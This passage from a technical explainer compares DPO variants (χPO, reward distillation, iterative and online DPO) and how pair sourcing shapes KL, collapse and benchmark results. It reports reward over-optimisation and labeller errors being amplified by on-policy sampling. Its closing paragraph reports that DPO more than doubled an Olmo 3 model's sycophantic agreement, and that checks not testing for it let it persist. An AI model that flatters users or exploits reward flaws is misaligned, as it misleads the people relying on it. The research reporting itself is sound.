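At the usual DPO setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one epoch, $\chi$PO and DPO perform equally well within the noise, but $\chi$PO degrades less when the settings are bad. At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO collapsed, while $\chi$PO lost only a few points. In a two-epoch run, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while $\chi$PO's kept rising and then levelled off.

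$\chi$PO also had a much lower KL than DPO at the same $\beta$. This is weaker evidence for $\chi$PO than it looks, because the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO, and a DPO user could reduce the KL by raising $\beta$. $\chi$PO also over-optimised, losing 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at $\beta = 0.05$. Training includes both the new link and the clipping, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

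### Matching an explicit reward

No penalty adds information about the quality of unlabelled completions, but a reward model can supply an estimate. Fisch and colleagues train one on the preference pairs and then fit the policy's implicit reward to it with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\left[\left(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)\right)^2\right].$$

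They call this reward distillation. The completions $y_1$ and $y_2$ need no label, so a developer can use as many pairs as the reward model can score. The developer can compute the scores once before training, and the policy generates nothing during training. IPO is the special case where the chosen completion always has a reward of 1 and the rejected one a reward of 0.

Distillation gives every pair a finite target. A reward difference of 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a margin of 20 nats, and the loss rises if the margin exceeds that. Distillation can also determine the probability of completions that nobody compared. In the running example, suppose the reward model has learned that A is one point better than B and scores C at −1. Adding unlabelled pairs of B and C to the distillation data then brings C's share to the ideal 4.7%. However, errors in the reward model carry over to the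 policy. If the reward model wrongly scores C at 1, C's share becomes 27%.

Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues states that the policy that minimises this loss is the ideal optimum for the explicit reward if the unlabelled pairs can include any two completions of any prompt. This coverage requirement is milder than the earlier one because extra pairs now require computation instead of human judgements. It still can't be met for text, so completions that the sampling distribution practically never produces remain unconstrained. An explicit KL penalty on the policy's own samples would constrain them, but distillation doesn't include one.

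The same paper combines distillation with pessimism by using several reward models and adding a forward KL term. For each batch, the loss uses only the reward model that the current policy matches best. The test used 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, relabelled by an "oracle" reward model that also provided the final scores. The researchers selected pairs so that the share in which the longer summary won varied from 20% to 80%, although the oracle tends to prefer longer summaries. The ensemble contained five reward models trained on subsets with different length preferences.

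When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every method that used distillation scored higher than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding a forward KL to ordinary DPO did not improve on distillation. The policy often matched the ensemble member whose length bias was opposite to that of the policy's training data, which suggests that the ensemble helped because it included a reward model without the misleading preference. Building such an ensemble requires someone to suspect a particular bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run gave no improvement.

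On the Anthropic Helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias, the gains nearly vanished. The ensemble method won 65.8% of comparisons with the supervised model, and DPO won 64.2%. Against DPO directly, the ensemble won 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%, while distillation from a single reward model won and lost equally often. These results concern reward and win rates, so they support distillation as protection against misleading labels more than as a way to limit KL.

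### When the constraint is too tight

Stronger penalties also limit improvement. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and every other answer has a reward of 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal optimum with a KL penalty gives the best answer a probability of 2.2%, while the optimum with $\chi$PO's penalty gives it less than 0.0011%. If the reward is right, both policies miss nearly all of the possible gain, and $\chi$PO's misses more despite its better guarantee. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this is bias, and their theorem accounts for it by giving only a weak guarantee relative to policies that the data cover badly.

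Someone who finds the penalty too conservative could replace it with a support constraint. The policy may then choose freely among completions whose reference probability is above some threshold $\epsilon$ and must give all others zero probability. With a threshold of one in a million or lower, the policy could always give the best answer. No completion could become more than $1/\epsilon$ times as likely as under the reference model, so the KL could not exceed $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is 13.8 nats at a threshold of one in a million. Within the support, however, the policy could still give all its probability to one overrated answer.

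For text, a threshold on whole completions would exclude almost everything, because even an ordinary summary may have a probability of $10^{-20}$. A threshold on each token is easier to apply. If the policy may only use tokens to which the reference policy gives at least 1% in context, it can't produce random strings. But over 53 tokens the KL could still reach 244 nats, more than twelve times the ideal limit of 20 nats.

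## Where the comparison pairs come from

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and change the pairs. The loss fixes probability ratios only among completions that the data can contain, so its constraints depend on the source of those completions. They come from the reference policy in the standard recipe, and from other models or people in many public datasets. They can also come from the current policy during training, in which case the data is called on-policy.

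Suppose the reference policy writes A and B about equally often and C one time in a million, and training has since raised the probability of C to 1%. The table shows what 10,000 more pairs would add.

| Who writes the completions | Expected pairs containing C | What the loss constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Another model that writes only A and B | 0 | the ratio of A to B |
| The reference policy | 0.02 | ratios among completions that were common before training |
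| The current policy | 199 | ratios among completions that are common now |

Pairs from another model may compare answers that the policy rarely generates and miss the ones it generates often. Pairs from the reference policy match the policy at the start of training but become outdated as it changes. Only on-policy pairs continue to match it, and they keep the quadratic part of the DPO loss acting like a KL penalty throughout training.

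### Fine-tuning the reference on chosen completions

For comparison pairs that the developer did not generate, Rafailov and colleagues recommend in the original DPO paper using the model that wrote the completions as the reference policy. If that model is unavailable, they recommend fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen completions and using the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the unknown distribution the completions came from.

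In the original example, the model starts with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% for A, B and C. Suppose another model wrote pairs of A and B only, and people chose A 73% of the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen completions moves the model to about 73% A, 27% B and almost no C. With $\beta = 1$, DPO then applies the same preference again by multiplying the odds of A against B by $e$, which gives 88% and 12% if C stays near zero. The final model's KL is 0.07 nats from the fine-tuned model, which is DPO's reference, but 0.55 from the original model.

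The advice therefore changes the reference and leaves the loss as it was. The new reference rarely produces completions that are missing from the data, but nothing in the loss keeps them rare. Fine-tuning would have removed C even if C had been the best answer. Rejected completions may also remain unlikely if they differ a lot from the chosen ones, which is why Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned on both.

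### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO replaces the fixed dataset with a loop:

1. The current policy writes two or more completions for each prompt.
2. A person, a reward model or a judge model labels them. If there are many completions per prompt, the best and worst usually form the pair.
3. The developer trains the policy on the new pairs with the DPO loss.
4. The updated policy writes the next set of completions.

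If the sets are small enough that each batch comes from the latest policy, the method is usually called online DPO.

Suppose earlier training compared only A with B and ended at the policy that gives C 90%. If this policy then generates two completions per prompt, both are C 81% of the time, and those pairs provide no training signal. The two completions differ in about 18% of pairs, and 98% of those include C. With enough labels and the original reference, only the ideal optimum minimizes the loss. Moving to that optimum reduces C's probability from 90% to 4.7%, raises the mean reward from −0.83 to 0.65, and lowers the KL from 1.16 nats to 0.20. HyPO's unlabelled samples would also have lowered C's probability, but only to about its reference share, because they contain no information about C's quality.

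### Which policy the KL is measured from

This correction assumes that the reference stays the same. Xiong and colleagues keep the original policy as the reference in every round, whereas a 2024 method by Hoang Tran uses the policy from the previous round. Xiong and colleagues note that resetting the reference resembles optimising the reward with no KL penalty.

The formula for the ideal optimum shows why. If each round reaches its optimum and then becomes the next reference, the policy after $k$ rounds is

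$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the ideal optimum for a coefficient of $\beta/k$. The table starts from the original reference policy with $\beta = 1$.

| Rounds | A | B | C | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7% | 25.6% | 4.7% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 87.4% | 11.8% | 0.8% | 0.09 | 0.51 |
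| 3 | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01 | 0.92 |

The KL from the previous policy shrinks while the KL from the original model grows. Each round satisfies its own limit of $2R/\beta$, but after $k$ rounds the limit on the KL from the original model is $k$ times as large. For rewards between −1 and 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, this limit reaches 200 nats after ten rounds. With a fixed reference, further rounds would leave the policy as it is in the first row.

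### What new pairs cost and what they miss

Iterative DPO loses much of DPO's simplicity. Like HyPO, it needs fresh samples and reference scores throughout training, but it also needs labels for those samples.

Human labels are expensive, so most developers use a reward model or a judge model, whose errors affect the policy. These errors can grow during training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the preference model's training pairs. If the labeller wrongly prefers some kind of completion, on-policy sampling finds more completions of that kind, and the labeller rewards them.

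Some completions never appear in the samples. If a policy gives a type of answer one time in 10,000, there is a 14% chance that 20,000 samples contain none. Even if that answer were a single string with a reference probability of $10^{-249}$, it would add only about 0.06 nats to the KL. It could still matter a great deal for safety if it is harmful.

Excellent answers can also be missing from the preference data, and then the policy never learns to give them. Xiong and colleagues address this with deliberate exploration, in which a variant of the main policy writes some of the completions.

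### Online and offline training in 2024

Tang and colleagues compared offline and online data on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. As in their comparison of loss functions, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the preference pairs. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. The online runs used the pairs to train a separate preference model, which then labelled completions from the current policy. Both used the IPO loss, so the results apply to DPO only by analogy.

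In both the online and offline runs, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. The online runs generally had higher win rates at the same KL and higher peaks on all four tasks, with the clearest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

They then changed the offline data. First, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This barely helped, except on Chatbot Arena. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

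Next, they used pairs in which the final online policy wrote both completions. These answers were much better than the starting model's, but training on them improved that model only slightly. This is consistent with a loss that constrains only ratios, because a model can learn which of two rare answers is better without becoming likely to write either. Training worked much better on pairs with one completion from the starting model and one from an early online policy, which compare what the model already writes with something better.

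The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, whereas the online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly but wrote better answers. Both methods lowered the probability of the chosen completions in the original dataset, and offline training lowered it more.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples help. On-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and reached a better result when the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the reference policy rarely wrote. The methods performed about equally when the reward favoured answers of about average length, which were already common. On-policy DPO also had a clear advantage when 95% of the preference data came from an artificially shortened distribution, so that the data overlapped little with the reference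 policy.

These results fit the ideal formula. If the best answers are already likely, the policy has to move only a little, and pairs from the reference policy still represent its outputs well after training. If the best answers are rare, the old pairs soon stop being representative. In a small synthetic problem, Tajwar and colleagues also saw the failure that the loss permits. As the number of prompts grew, offline training lowered the probability of both completions in the pairs and shifted that probability to responses outside the data.

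Reusing samples may reduce how many new ones are needed. In experiments with PPO on the short-answer task, eight gradient updates on the same samples worked about as well as one. PPO ignores samples that have become too outdated, and a simpler method without that safeguard got worse with heavy reuse.

Both studies used models that are now old and small. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy's size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly.

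### Coverage or easier judging

The online advantage is puzzling because the labels on new samples come from a model trained on the same preference pairs, so sampling adds no new human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of rewards and both methods optimise exactly. This holds regardless of the data's coverage.

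In practice, they still found a gap between online and offline DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters for both methods. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the amount of preference data. The reference in each run was the policy that had written the summaries, so a round that started from an offline DPO policy measured KL from that policy.

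Song and colleagues attribute the gap to coverage, since offline methods can't control the KL on completions missing from the data. Swamy, who also co-wrote that paper, and his colleagues accept this as part of the explanation. They object that adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, that some methods without a reference policy perform well, and that their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser. The last objection is weaker than it looks because the online runs applied that regulariser to completions the policy had recently written.

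Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data rules out a simple version of the coverage explanation, in which good answers only have to appear in the data. The shuffled data contained everything that the successful online policies had written. The experiment does not rule out the coverage condition in Song and colleagues' theorem, which requires the data to cover the policy that training returns, because an offline run can end at a policy that the online run never reached.

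Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that is good under that rule. Offline DPO has to search among all policies, including those whose implicit rewards are complicated. In support, they found that:

- separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards, even on familiar data
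- a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size
- nearly tripling the number of training examples with prompts from the supervised dataset barely improved online DPO

Two other experiments tested cases where judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and online training added only about one point. But two-word summaries also have far fewer possible completions, so the coverage explanation predicts a smaller gap too. In the second, the reward was the word overlap with a particular human summary, and online training brought no improvement. The summaries were of normal length, so the coverage problem remained. However, a reward model can't predict this overlap well without knowing the human summary, so the new labels were probably poor. The second test shows that fresh samples are useful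 only with a good judge, but not how much they then help control KL.

The two explanations can both be right, because coverage concerns where the policy can move without changing the loss, while the relative ease of judging concerns how accurate the labels on new completions are. Swamy and colleagues mostly report win rates, which bear more directly on label accuracy.

### How sampling changes the optimum

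Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when the current policy influences both the pairs and the reference. Their main analysis concerns IPO with unlimited labels and full coverage. If $\mu$ is the distribution that writes the completions and $\tau$ is the KL coefficient, the optimum is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,P(y \succ y'),\; y'\sim\mu\right),$$

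where the probability in the exponent is the average chance that $y$ beats a completion from $\mu$. Changing the source of the pairs therefore changes the optimum even when nothing is missing from the data. DPO avoids this if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy class is unrestricted.

Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and always prefer both to any other answer. If A and B make up only 2% of the samples, IPO's best margin between them is 0.05 nats at $\tau = 0.1$, because each wins nearly every comparison. If the policy has improved and writes only A and B, the best margin is 2.3 nats. On-policy sampling therefore widens the margin between good answers, but it also makes the policy less varied.

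Repeated rounds can strengthen this effect. Chen and colleagues prove that if preferences follow a consistent ranking in a strong sense, as Bradley-Terry preferences do, and each round uses the previous policy as the reference, all the probability eventually goes to the top answer. The table of rounds above shows the same collapse. Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated.

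If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never converge. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. With a fixed uniform reference, fully on-policy pairs and $\tau = 0.1$, the paper's condition implies that the policy keeps oscillating. Drawing half of the samples from a fixed uniform source makes an even split between A, B and C stable, and so does doubling $\tau$. If the reference is always the previous policy, no choice of $\tau$ makes the even split stable.

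The simulations of these updates used preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, with four answers per prompt. They showed both oscillation and collapse, but they apply the formulas directly and don't train language models. Cycles were rare, with 118 cyclic cases against 4,924 consistently ranked ones. Some of the cycles may come from the method, which picked a random quality criterion for each pair of answers. An appendix reports similar behaviour for DPO. The collapse result seems more relevant in practice, because it requires only ordinary preferences and a reference that is reset every round.

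### What open recipes do

Developers of recent open models still use pairs from other models, even though the 2024 experiments favoured on-policy data. *Tulu 3* (2024) included some on-policy pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) instead describes delta learning, which relies on a clear difference in quality between the two completions. Qwen3-32B, another developer's model, wrote the chosen reasoning traces, and the rejected responses were deliberately worse.

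Further supervised training on the Qwen3-32B traces made Olmo 3 worse, but using them as the chosen answers in preference pairs made it better. For the 32B reasoning model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2% to 70.7% and on the coding test LiveCodeBench from 75.8% to 81.9%, but lowered the IFEval score from 83.9% to 80.6%. The loss constrained only the ratios between other models' answers, so Olmo's own answers must have improved through shared parameters. Earlier supervised training on reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, a model related to Qwen3-32B, may have helped.

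Both recipes use a version of DPO that divides each completion's log-ratio by its length, with $\beta = 5$. For a 500-token answer, this corresponds to an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.01. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the ideal optimum of this loss can change an answer's log-probability by up to 0.4 nats per token, or 200 nats over 500 tokens. The limit is therefore as loose as at the low $\beta$ of other recent recipes, and it grows with the answer's length.

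The published settings and scores give little information about the KL. *Tulu 3* lists $\beta$ as the "KL penalty coefficient", which is a setting, not a measurement. The main results in *Olmo 3* give benchmark scores after each stage but no KL from the reference. For its 32B model, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tried five DPO learning rates and selected the best-performing one. The learning rate also affects how far the policy moves, so choosing it by benchmark scores indirectly sets the KL.

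Benchmarks can also miss changes that the pairs were never meant to cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 7B version of Olmo 3, whose DPO data included 125,000 pairs with a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced more sycophancy than training on only the GPT-judged pairs. The increase persisted through the final reinforcement learning stage, in which the model trained on its own samples. That stage rewarded answers that passed automatic checks, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems, and sycophantic answers can go unpenalised if none of the checks test for sycophancy.
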